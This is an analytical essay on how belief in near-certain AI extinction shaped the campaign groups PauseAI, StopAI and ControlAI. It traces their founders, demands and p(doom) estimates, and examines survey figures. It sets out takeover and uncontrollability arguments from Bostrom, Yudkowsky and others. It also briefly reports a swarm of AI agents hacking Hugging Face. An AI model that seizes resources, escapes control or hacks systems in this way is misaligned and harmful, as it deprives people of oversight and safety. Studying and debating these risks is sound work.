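# How belief in near-certain AI doom shaped PauseAI, StopAI and ControlAI

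## Who are PauseAI, StopAI and ControlAI, and what is near-certain doom?

PauseAI, StopAI and ControlAI are campaign groups that want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, because their leaders think it could kill everyone. PauseAI started in the Netherlands in 2023 and organises lawful protests through chapters around the world. StopAI, also spelled Stop AI, is a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. ControlAI has British and American arms and lobbies legislators. All three draw on an older debate among AI researchers and philosophers, some of whom think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. It is often unclear whether the campaigners are that confident.

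### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. There is no settled test for either, and the campaigners define them differently. StopAI's proposal setting out its demands defines AGI as AI that is more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human in every domain, which is above human level. ControlAI's main web page, *Superintelligent AI*, defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, whereas most other definitions are based on skill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 article for the British radio station LBC, the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, described it as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no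 human can control. These two definitions assume part of what is in dispute. People agree that something uncontrollable and stronger than every government would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether AI that outperforms us at most tasks would have those properties.

The dispute is largely about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Morgan (2026), who reported on StopAI for the magazine UnHerd, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A powerful AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and it continues even when this means human extinction. It does so because its instructions left out everything else that humans care about, not because it is hostile to them. The owners of a weak system would notice the mistake and switch it off, but the fear is that with a superintelligence they would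 get no second chance.

People in this field often state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A p(doom) means little unless the reader knows which outcome it covers, by when, and on what condition, and people's estimates differ on all three. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, which Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports without a deadline. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, calls an "existential catastrophe" the most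 likely outcome on the current path of development in Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. His claim applies only if development stays on that path, and "existential catastrophe" usually includes outcomes other than extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control.

A pause is a halt to training more capable AI that ends once developers meet stated safety conditions. A ban on superintelligence is a legal prohibition on developing it, either permanent or with no set end. PauseAI asks for a pause, while StopAI and ControlAI ask for versions of a ban. Miotti argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 combines the two. It would ban superintelligence outright and, as Global News reported, pause other advanced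 AI development until federal guidelines are in place. A pause that lasts until someone proves the technology safe is also a ban in practice if no such proof is possible, and StopAI's members believe that it is not.

### The "if" in near-certain doom

Near-certain doom is the view that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost surely kill everyone. Someone who sees a moderate risk puts the probability of extinction between 1 and 30 percent, which is too high to accept but well short of likely. Hinton's estimate falls in that range. Hubinger's estimate may or may not, because he gave only a lower bound.

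The near-certain view is conditional, and it is easy to lose the condition. Let B stand for the event that someone builds superintelligence with roughly present methods, and D for human extinction caused by AI. Leaving aside disasters that weaker AI might cause,

P(D) = P(B) × P(D | B)

where the last term is the probability of extinction given that someone builds it. Near-certain doom is a claim about that last term alone. Take a campaigner who puts it at 95 percent and who thinks that, without political action, there is a 90 percent chance of someone building the thing (both numbers are invented for the example). Their overall p(doom) is about 86 percent. If a treaty then cut the chance of building it to 10 percent, their p(doom) would drop to 9.5 percent, though they had not changed their mind about the technology at all. Alignment researchers try to lower the second factor. Campaigners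 for a pause or a ban work on the first.

A person can therefore believe "if anyone builds it, we die" without believing "we will die", and can expect to prevent it from being built. StopAI's proposal states flatly that AGI will cause our extinction if development continues, but also that a small group could "very easily" stop that development by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI's international body, said the public alarm of late summer 2026 had given him hope that "we could actually survive this situation", in a Guardian report preserved as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

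Critics sometimes drop the condition. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, complained to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others like him keep insisting that extinction is imminent. Yet the title of Yudkowsky's book mentioned in the same remark, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. Her complaint is still partly fair, because anyone who accepts the conditional and expects companies to build superintelligence within a few years, with nobody stopping them, also holds the unconditional belief. Campaigners sometimes drop the condition too. Among the StopAI slogans that Morgan records, "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die" includes it, but a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All" does not.

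### Spring 2023

Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, extinction by AI was mostly a subject for theorists and philosophers. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed, including Elon Musk, but the labs continued training. The signatories listed propaganda and job losses alongside the loss of control over civilisation, so signing did not commit anyone to a belief in extinction.

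In May Hinton left Google to warn about AI. Weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the whole world should make it a priority to lower the risk of AI causing human extinction, as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to society at large. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

That second document contains no demand and no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 99. It ranks the problem with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, which is a weaker claim than that the risks are equally large. Campaigners have tended to blur this distinction. The headline on ControlAI's site, for example, is that top experts see an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". Still, the statement gave campaigners a concession from the people building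 the technology that it might kill everyone, and StopAI's proposal relies on that concession in its opening paragraphs. PauseAI took its demand and, according to Goldman, its name from the March letter.

### The three groups

Transformer, a newsletter on AI politics, profiled all three groups in *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Most of the basic facts here come from that guide and the groups' own websites.

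| | PauseAI | StopAI | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Joep Meindertsma | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter | Andrea Miotti |
| Start | Utrecht, May 2023 | San Francisco Bay Area, 2024 | 2023, as an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture |
| Legal form | Dutch foundation, with separate bodies in some countries | Describes itself as a "civil resistance organization" | British company limited by guarantee; American 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
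| Main demand | Temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI | Permanent ban on AGI | Worldwide prohibition of superintelligence |
| Main tactic | Lawful protest | Civil disobedience | Briefing lawmakers, media campaigns |

Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold to start PauseAI, whose first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation behind the international organisation, was founded later, on 13 February 2024, and has had charity status since that day, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Meindertsma now chairs the foundation's unpaid board of three, and Fournes, a former deep learning engineer, runs the organisation day to day.

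The international organisation, PauseAI Global, coordinates the movement and manages the shared website and main social media accounts. The national groups typically have their own legal entity and, according to PauseAI, decide their own national strategy. In a later version of PauseAI's description, it is a somewhat more centralised "federation", in which an organising director at PauseAI Global manages the national directors. In practice, the ties between PauseAI Global and the national groups differ by country.

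PauseAI US is a separate organisation, founded and led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare. She has appealed for donations specifically for PauseAI US in *AMA PauseAI US needs money*. PauseAI UK is run by Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who suspended his doctorate at Oxford to do so, and has relied more on PauseAI Global for money. Its staff disclosed in *One year of PauseAI UK* that PauseAI Global could fund them only until the middle of 2026 and that they had no funding arranged after that. The branch was still organising marches that November.

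PauseAI Global raises money through donations, merchandise and grants, and Goldman names the Future of Life Institute as its largest single funder. (The institute also funds Transformer's publisher, as the newsletter discloses.) The movement has groups in 17 countries, according to the report in Formosa Deportiva, and volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the news that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week of September 2026 when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Street turnout is a better guide to how many people will act, because signing up only means filling in a form on a website. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put peak attendance at about 300 for a London march in February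 2026, which PauseAI UK organised with a new group named Pull the Plug, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. News' *‘Risk of human extinction’* (2026) reported "hundreds" at another London march in November, which is too imprecise to show whether turnout had risen along with sign-ups.

StopAI came out of PauseAI. Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, meaning open, nonviolent lawbreaking with acceptance of arrest, which PauseAI forbids. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Accounts agree that StopAI was founded in 2024, and it must have formed between February and October. According to a PauseAI US statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group held a joint protest with Kirchner on 12 February, when he was still campaigning under the name "No AGI". By October, as Techdirt notes, a post on the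 forum LessWrong had explained why StopAI was barricading OpenAI.

Most press accounts name Kirchner and Reichstadter as StopAI's two founders, but a July 2025 press release from the group lists a third, Derek Allen (StopAI, 2025). Kirchner and Reichstadter are no longer members. StopAI's current leaders say the group removed both in 2025, whereas Morgan writes that Reichstadter left in August of that year amid internal disputes. StopAI had five co-leaders in April 2026.

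ControlAI is the most professional of the three. It grew out of Conjecture, whose head, Connor Leahy, now directs ControlAI's American work, according to ControlAI. It was running campaigns by November 2023, when it hired a blimp to fly over the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, so it is older than StopAI and at most a few months younger than PauseAI. According to ControlAI's *About Us* page, the British arm is a company without shareholders, and the American arm is a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt nonprofit that may lobby far more freely than an ordinary charity. The page lists nine staff, but it omits Leahy and is probably out of date. The American arm's entry in the Bundestag lobby register, which covers organisations that lobby the German parliament, lists donations as its main source of income for 2025.

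ControlAI does not organise demonstrations. It measures its reach by how many lawmakers it has briefed and how many people read its weekly newsletter. By August 2026 it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers across the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and in June 2026 it said the newsletter had over 200,000 readers.

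## Where did the founders get the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone?

Before ChatGPT came out, Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had already written down most of the case that superintelligence would kill everyone. Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI more or less read their work and became afraid. The best evidence of where Andrea Miotti of ControlAI got the belief is where he used to work. StopAI's founders seem to have reached it largely without the books, and they defend it with a premise that Yudkowsky rejects.

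### Bostrom and Yudkowsky

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) titled "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom argues that the first AI to go well beyond human ability might gain such a lead that nobody could stop it from shaping the future. We couldn't infer its goals from its intelligence, since a very capable mind can in principle pursue almost any aim, including a pointless one. But almost any aim would give it a reason to gather resources and remove threats. Humans might be a threat, and we are made of matter it could use for something else. Bostrom concludes that we could easily go extinct.

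By "default" Bostrom meant what happens unless somebody works out how to control such a system first, and he spent much of the rest of the book on ways to do that. His argument doesn't include a probability, and a reader could finish it alarmed or merely intrigued. The interviewer in *Letter from Utopia*, for example, admired Bostrom's prose for "calmly outlining unprecedented urgencies" and then wanted to study how public intellectuals write.

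Yudkowsky was much less calm in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which he posted in June 2022. He took Bostrom's points about goals and resources as given and added 43 numbered reasons to expect disaster. His central reason is that alignment has to work on the first try with a dangerously capable system, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. He also argued that current training methods shape a system's behavior but don't give its makers a reliable way to choose its goals.

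He conceded two points in that essay that bear on the campaigners. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He also saw little hope in simply declining to build one. Because chips and know-how spread, restraint by the leading companies would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

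"AGI Ruin" lacked a demand that a protest movement could take up. Yudkowsky supplied one on 29 March 2023, in an essay for TIME magazine. He had not signed the open letter for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. If anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, he wrote, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and he wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. This conditional prediction of near-certain doom appeared in a mass-market magazine less than two months before PauseAI began.

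### Joep Meindertsma

Of all the founders, Meindertsma has the clearest link to Bostrom. WIRED's 2023 profile of PauseAI traced his worry to *Superintelligence*. Meindertsma, who ran a software company and had earlier co-founded a platform for online democracy, gave a fuller account in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. He said that for about seven years he had thought of AI safety as an "abstract, but very interesting topic", and had assumed that it would not affect him or his family and that somebody else would fix it. Seven years before GPT-4 would be 2016, two years after Bostrom's book, which is consistent with WIRED's account.

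Then GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out. He told Greenberg that around the launch of GPT-4 he cried every few days for perhaps two months. In retrospect he called it "a process of grief" and compared it to being diagnosed with a disease that might kill him. He also felt that everybody around him was crazy, because people would agree that the risk was real and then carry on as if it were not. GPT-4 launched in mid-March 2023 and PauseAI started in May, so he must have founded it during this period of grief or just after.

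He described realising that something he had long thought possible could happen in his lifetime, and soon. He did not describe hearing a new argument in that period. In the previous section's formula, GPT-4 raised his estimate of P(B), the chance that someone builds superintelligence, at least within the years he cared about. It may not have changed his estimate of P(D | B).

The case Meindertsma made to Greenberg also differed from Bostrom's. As a software engineer, he worried first about hacking. He estimated that an unknown security flaw cost around $100,000 to buy. An AI that could find such flaws for a few cents would, he argued, help attackers at once, while defenders would need weeks to patch their systems. Greenberg suggested that intelligence is many separate abilities and that people who talk about "superintelligence" treat it as one. Meindertsma agreed, and said people should talk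 more about which capabilities are dangerous.

One of Meindertsma's ideas does sound like Bostrom. Some people who want to speed up AI development argue that everyone should have their own superintelligent AI. Meindertsma brought up this argument himself and answered that he feared such a world would quickly collapse into one with a single superintelligence. Bostrom wrote at length about how one AI might come to dominate all the others. Given what WIRED reported, Meindertsma may well have taken the idea from Bostrom's book, though plenty of people have had it without reading it.

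There is less evidence connecting Meindertsma with Yudkowsky. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence* includes the line "if we go ahead on this everyone will die", which comes from Yudkowsky's TIME essay. But the line appears in a list of expert warnings, beside milder ones from Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Meindertsma doesn't say there that it persuaded him. The essay came out during the weeks he remembers as a time of grief, so it may have influenced him, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

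Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that many people deny the danger of superintelligence because they see nothing they could do about it. He suggested that if the bad news comes with something to do, such as joining a protest or writing to a representative, "maybe they are more likely to actually believe the bad piece of news." If he is right, some members of PauseAI believe in the danger partly because they joined a campaign against it.

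### Andrea Miotti and Conjecture

Miotti tends to write about the danger rather than himself. In *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, he argues from recent events, saying that Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find and exploit serious security flaws in every major operating system, and that AI systems themselves are becoming threats, where previously the threat was the humans using them. His official biography, ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, bases its claim of extinction risk on what "AI experts assess". These are sensible reasons to give a legislator, but they don't explain how he became convinced. Claude Mythos can't have been the cause, since he founded ControlAI three years before Anthropic announced the model.

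His career is more informative. Before starting ControlAI, he worked on policy at Conjecture, the AI company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022. Leahy told the podcast Technology and Security that Conjecture was the latest step in his career goal "of addressing the problems of AI control". Leahy's alarm goes back further than Meindertsma's. The notes for CEOInterviews' *AI — Will It End The World?* (2026) say he responded to "ChatGPT 2", presumably OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, with "Oh shit." He later founded EleutherAI, an online community that built open-source counterparts of OpenAI's models.

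A profile of Leahy on the website Prometheus Root contrasts him with Yudkowsky, saying that Yudkowsky speaks from philosophy and Leahy from experience training AI systems. This contrast is a little too simple. The same profile lists a 2022 interview with Leahy on "Dignity, Conjecture, and the Alignment Problem", and "dignity" probably alludes to a post Yudkowsky published that April about how to behave well when you expect humanity to lose.

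The belief plausibly passed from Yudkowsky to Leahy to Miotti, but the last step is an inference. With three others, Miotti and Leahy wrote *The Compendium* (2024), which Prometheus Root describes as a book-length case for extinction risk aimed at non-technical readers. They also discussed how to avoid extinction on ControlAI's podcast, in *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy*. These works show that they agree, but not who persuaded whom. Miotti may have been worried before he joined an alignment company, since people who look for work at one usually already think AI could be dangerous.

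ControlAI's founder came out of Conjecture. In June 2023, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* introduced it as a company focused on making AI systems "boundable and corrigible". This meant that people could limit what a system can do and correct it when it went wrong. Nobody would found such a company if they thought control was impossible in principle. The group therefore thought that the problem was unsolved and that the industry was racing ahead anyway, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to StopAI's.

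### Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner

Reichstadter told Morgan that it first occurred to him in college that very powerful AI could do people serious harm. He was 45 in 2025, so if he studied at the usual age, this was more than a decade before Bostrom's book. He took a degree in physics and mathematics and then worked as a jeweller for 20 years. ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 made the fear concrete. Meindertsma, too, had had the idea for years before a product release made it feel urgent.

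By then he was an experienced protester. In April 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. "Civil resistance works," he said in a video from the bridge. Both protests came before ChatGPT was released. Climate and abortion activism gave him his method before he thought of using it on AI companies, but he got his belief about AI elsewhere.

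He probably moved to San Francisco in 2024. Morgan writes that he first came that year, after meeting Kirchner through PauseAI, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who writes AI Panic, also gives 2024 in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, instead says that he put his jewellery career on hold and moved there in 2022.

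Weiss-Blatt's article is hostile to StopAI, but it contains much of what is publicly known about Kirchner. He had a background in mechanical and electrical engineering, worked as an electrical technician and then delivered food for DoorDash. After moving from Seattle to San Francisco, he lived in a homeless shelter for four months. Weiss-Blatt mentions no activism by him before AI. The description of StopAI as an offshoot of climate protest fits Reichstadter's past and the groups StopAI took as models, Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, but it doesn't fit Kirchner.

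When PauseAI (2024) announced the joint protest outside OpenAI in February 2024, it credited Kirchner with an argument he called "the Psychological Threat". He argued that many people find meaning in their work and don't want a machine to do it for them, and that this would be a loss even if AGI never killed anyone. After StopAI had formed, he said in an interview quoted by Techdirt that "our primary concern is extinction" and that the group's emotional motivation was to keep the people they loved from dying. The two arguments are compatible, and StopAI's proposal lists mass job loss alongside extinction. But Kirchner seems never to have explained in public how he became convinced of the extinction argument.

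PauseAI may have contributed to the belief, since both men were involved in it before they founded StopAI. Reichstadter was already frightened before PauseAI existed, so it gave him an ally rather than the belief itself. Kirchner might have learned more there, though he already had his own campaign, "No AGI," by the time of the joint protest.

Neither man seems to have regarded Yudkowsky as an authority. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, had started his own hunger strike within days of Reichstadter's, and an interviewer asked why Yudkowsky had not. "People can find many different reasons not to do things," Reichstadter replied in *Day 16 Hunger Strike*. He also said that he had talked to hundreds or thousands of people on the street, and that many of them immediately agreed that AI would end up killing everyone. He seems to see the belief as close to common sense and to think that people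 lack courage, and one part of the interview is headed "Courage, not rational argument".

### The impossibility argument

In the same interview, Reichstadter said StopAI was founded on the view that superintelligence is "inherently too dangerous of a technology ever to be built". He said PauseAI holds only that nobody should build it until they can do so safely. StopAI's principle also separates it from Yudkowsky, who thinks people could align a superintelligence given enough time and understanding.

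StopAI is one of several voices doubting that AI can be made safe. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that he had no idea how to build a provably safe AI, or even how to define one exactly, and he granted that people who call it impossible have strong arguments. He still asked for a pause because a pause, unlike superhuman AI, can be reversed. StopAI makes a stronger claim, which could have come from any of three people.

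The best known of the founders' sources is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he pointed out that nobody has formally established that humans can control AGI or superintelligence, and gathered arguments and evidence from several fields to show that they cannot control it fully. Forrest Landry, an independent philosopher, argues that self-sustaining machines would gradually make the planet unfit for humans. Remmelt Ellen has published with Landry and helped to organise StopAI's early protests. Techdirt quotes him calling Kirchner and Reichstadter "my co-organizers".

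Ellen is the only one of the three with a documented tie to the group. In the press release for its blockade of OpenAI in October 2024, StopAI put the chance of AGI causing extinction above 99 percent because, it said, nobody can prove by experiment or mathematics that an AGI won't eventually want something that leads to our extinction. This does not follow, since the lack of a proof that AGI is safe doesn't show that it will almost certainly kill us. Ellen called the sentence "a reasoning leap" by a colleague and set out his own argument to fill the gap.

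Ellen's argument starts from Landry's account of what machines need, in which hardware tolerates or needs conditions that would kill a human body, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals. The parts of an AGI would wear out, and the system would keep replacing, copying and modifying them. Variants that were better at getting themselves maintained and reproduced would become more common, much as in biological evolution. Over a long period, the machines would change their surroundings to suit their own needs, whatever goals the AGI had at the start. Ellen thinks no control system could prevent this, because it would have to detect and correct the effects of a hugely complex technology on the entire world. For this claim, he referred readers to Yampolskiy's catalogue of the limits of control.

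Unlike Bostrom's argument, this one does not depend on the AI having the wrong goals. On this view, even a perfectly well-meaning AGI would kill us, just more slowly. If that is correct, alignment research can't help and only a permanent ban makes sense. However, the argument depends almost entirely on the claim about control. Yampolskiy argues that control can't be complete, but incomplete control may still be enough. Human bodies don't detect every cancerous cell, yet most of us live for decades. Ellen would answer that the failures add up over a long enough time, but an AGI far more capable than we are might also be far better at controlling its own parts.

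StopAI had access to the impossibility argument from at least October 2024, through someone inside the group, but its founders probably didn't get their conviction from it, or not mainly. Ellen thought that AGI within a year "makes no sense", and that the extinction he described could take a very long time. But Kirchner, in an October 2024 interview quoted by Techdirt, said that we might be "dead here pretty soon", or might hand over control within a few years and so ensure our extinction later. According to the same article, the original version of StopAI's website warned of "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI keeps rewriting itself into something more capable. That idea is central to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments, but Ellen thought it was a bad model of how AI would cope with the messiness of the real world.

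Kirchner's later wording doesn't fit the impossibility argument well either, because it suggests he wasn't sure that people would lose control. "If we lose control of it, it will very likely cause human extinction," he told Campbell (2025), in *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence*.

Two months later, StopAI wrote in a press release that there could be no experimental evidence that an AI smarter than all of humanity would "stay safe forever", so nobody should build one. It said the burden of proof lies with the developers. This precautionary argument requires only that safety be unprovable, whereas Ellen tried to show that disaster was unavoidable. The press release cites a survey of AI researchers, interviews with Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman, an AI benchmark and an opinion poll. It does not mention Ellen, Landry, Yampolskiy, Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

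The founders could also have come across the idea almost anywhere. ControlAI quotes Yampolskiy on its campaign page ("we cannot control what lies beyond our comprehension"), although the group grew out of a company that was trying to build controllable AI. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* dismissed current safety efforts as insufficient but asked only for a halt until there had been "a proper discussion on AI safety". Similar phrasing is weak evidence of who influenced whom. In August 2025, as Techdirt records, StopAI warned of superintelligence "covering the earth in datacenters". That image could come from Landry's idea of machines remaking the planet to suit themselves, or just as easily from Bostrom's idea of an AI gathering resources for some goal of its own.

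## How certain of extinction are these groups?

Of the three groups, StopAI has claimed most clearly that doom is nearly certain. Two leaders of PauseAI have given personal estimates of around a one in two chance of doom, and ControlAI writes only of a "risk". But at least one of those PauseAI leaders thinks that trying to build superintelligence now would almost surely end very badly for humanity.

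### The leaders' numbers

Meindertsma's p(doom) is 40 percent. By October 2024, PauseAI had added him to its *List of p(doom) values*, a web page that ranks estimates from 22 people, including researchers, executives and commentators. According to a note beside his name, the "remaining 60%" is largely "we can pause". His figure covers more than extinction, because PauseAI's definition of doom also includes a nuclear war caused by AI, a social collapse after a cyberattack, or a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. His entry doesn't specify a time frame.

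The note about pausing is more revealing than the number, because it means that most of Meindertsma's hope rests on people not building superintelligence. In the first section's notation, P(D | B) is P(D) divided by P(B). Suppose that 50 of his 60 points stand for a pause (an invented split, since the note gives no figure, only "largely"). Then the chance that someone builds superintelligence is 50 percent, and the chance of doom if they do is 40/50, or 80 percent. If a pause accounts for barely half of the 60 points, the chance of doom if someone builds it is about 57 percent, and if a pause accounts for all of them, it is 100 percent. These figures are rough, because they assume that a pause removes the danger completely and that doom comes only from superintelligence. Still, they put his probability of doom if superintelligence is built well above a moderate risk.

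He sounded calmer in April 2024, when he told Clearer Thinking that training a new AI model was "probably safe". But he was talking about a single training run, and he put the chance that the next one would produce a dangerous AI at more than 1 percent. If each of 50 runs (again an invented number) carried an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one dangerous AI would be about 40 percent.

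In *SAFETY FIRST*, WIRED's profile of PauseAI (Meaker, 2023), he said that every goodbye to his parents or friends felt "like it could be the last time". This doesn't necessarily show that he was certain of extinction, since a patient with a 40 percent chance of dying might well say the same.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US gave Shapira her figure in about mid-2026, in the Doom Debates podcast episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*: "It's probably 50 to 60% now. I used to be lower." She didn't define the outcome or set a deadline. She gave another 15 to 20 percent to "us getting lucky somehow", which leaves 20 to 35 percent, presumably for somebody stepping in. The same division as before puts her chance of doom at 71 to 80 percent if nobody steps in.

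Later in the interview she said that if people attempted superintelligence now, it was "overwhelmingly almost guaranteed" that the result would be very bad for us. This is a stronger claim than her 80 percent, but the difference matters little, because she had introduced that number by saying "I don't truly think this way" and her main point was that the risk was intolerable.

Maxime Fournes does not seem to have given a probability of extinction. In September 2026, he wrote in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* that "for the first time in a very long time" he and his colleagues thought things might go well for humanity. Presumably they had expected things to go badly before that.

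Joseph Miller, Miotti, Leahy, Reichstadter and Kirchner may each have given a personal figure somewhere, but the best guide to their views is what they and their groups have said in words. StopAI is the exception because its October 2024 press release gave a figure of more than 99 percent, which is near-certain doom. Remmelt Ellen, however, envisioned a much slower extinction than Kirchner did.

Some people outside these groups are at least as pessimistic. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such estimates, records Yudkowsky's 2022 probability of AGI "killing literally everyone" as about 100 percent. Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him, gave 77 percent in 2021 for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, gives a lower estimate than either. Hers is close to that of Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google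 DeepMind, companies she protests against. Irving compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

### The official wording

ControlAI writes on its website that human extinction is "possible" and that building superintelligence "would risk our extinction as a species". These claims, like the one-sentence statement of 2023, are compatible with almost any probability of extinction. ControlAI adds that humanity can choose a different future and that "there is a narrow path through". This suggests a more pessimistic view, since calling the path narrow implies that most other ways forward end badly.

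PauseAI's official pages vary more. In the summary of one page, PauseAI writes that superintelligent AI "could cause human extinction", and in the summary of another, that the likelihood of an AI takeover "becomes very high" as AI surpasses human capabilities. On a third page, it sees only a "small but realistic chance" that superintelligence is very close. These claims are compatible, because a person can think that superintelligence probably won't arrive next year but would probably take over if it did.

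According to Gazetteer SF's 2026 local news report *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, StopAI's members believe that AI "will likely lead to human extinction". This is the reporter's paraphrase and is much milder than the group's earlier estimate of 99 percent. Perhaps the reporter softened the claim, or the group did after its founders left.

### Where the 14 percent comes from

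Meindertsma has used a lower number in public than his own estimate. In July 2025 he asked Corporate Crime Reporter whether anyone would board the test flight of a new plane if airplane engineers thought it had a 14 percent chance of crashing. The 14 percent is an average from surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016.

In the 2023 edition, respondents to one version of the question estimated the probability that, within the next 100 years, advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean answer was 14.4 percent and the median was 5 percent. These figures include more than extinction, because "disempowerment" means that people survive but permanently lose control over their future.

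Corporate Crime Reporter described the 14 percent as the chance of very bad outcomes "once we build a superintelligent AI". The 2023 question had no such condition. The description fits the 2022 survey better, in which AI Impacts told researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be. But the article defined superintelligent AI as "vastly more intelligent than humans", a stronger condition than the one in the 2022 survey.

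The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers give very high answers. If five researchers answered 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent, the median would be 10 percent and the mean 18.2 percent. If the last researcher answered 90 percent instead of 50, the mean would rise to 26.2 percent and the median would stay at 10. The median better represents a typical researcher's view, while the mean also reflects how worried the minority is.

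Meindertsma's comparison suggests that the typical engineer expects a 14 percent chance of a crash, but the typical researcher in the 2023 survey gave a figure of 5 percent. PauseAI is more careful on its list. An early draft gave the 2022 median, 5 percent, and the later version gives 5 to 10 percent for 2023, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question.

AI Impacts published the fourth edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of six leading AI venues, such as NeurIPS. They received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 18.3 percent and the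 median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. The researchers also pooled the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question. Of these, 51 percent put the risk at 10 percent or more and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

The doubling of the median may reflect quite a small change of opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, and only just over half of the pooled answers were 10 or more. If a few of those had been 5 instead, the median would have dropped below 10, while the mean would hardly have moved.

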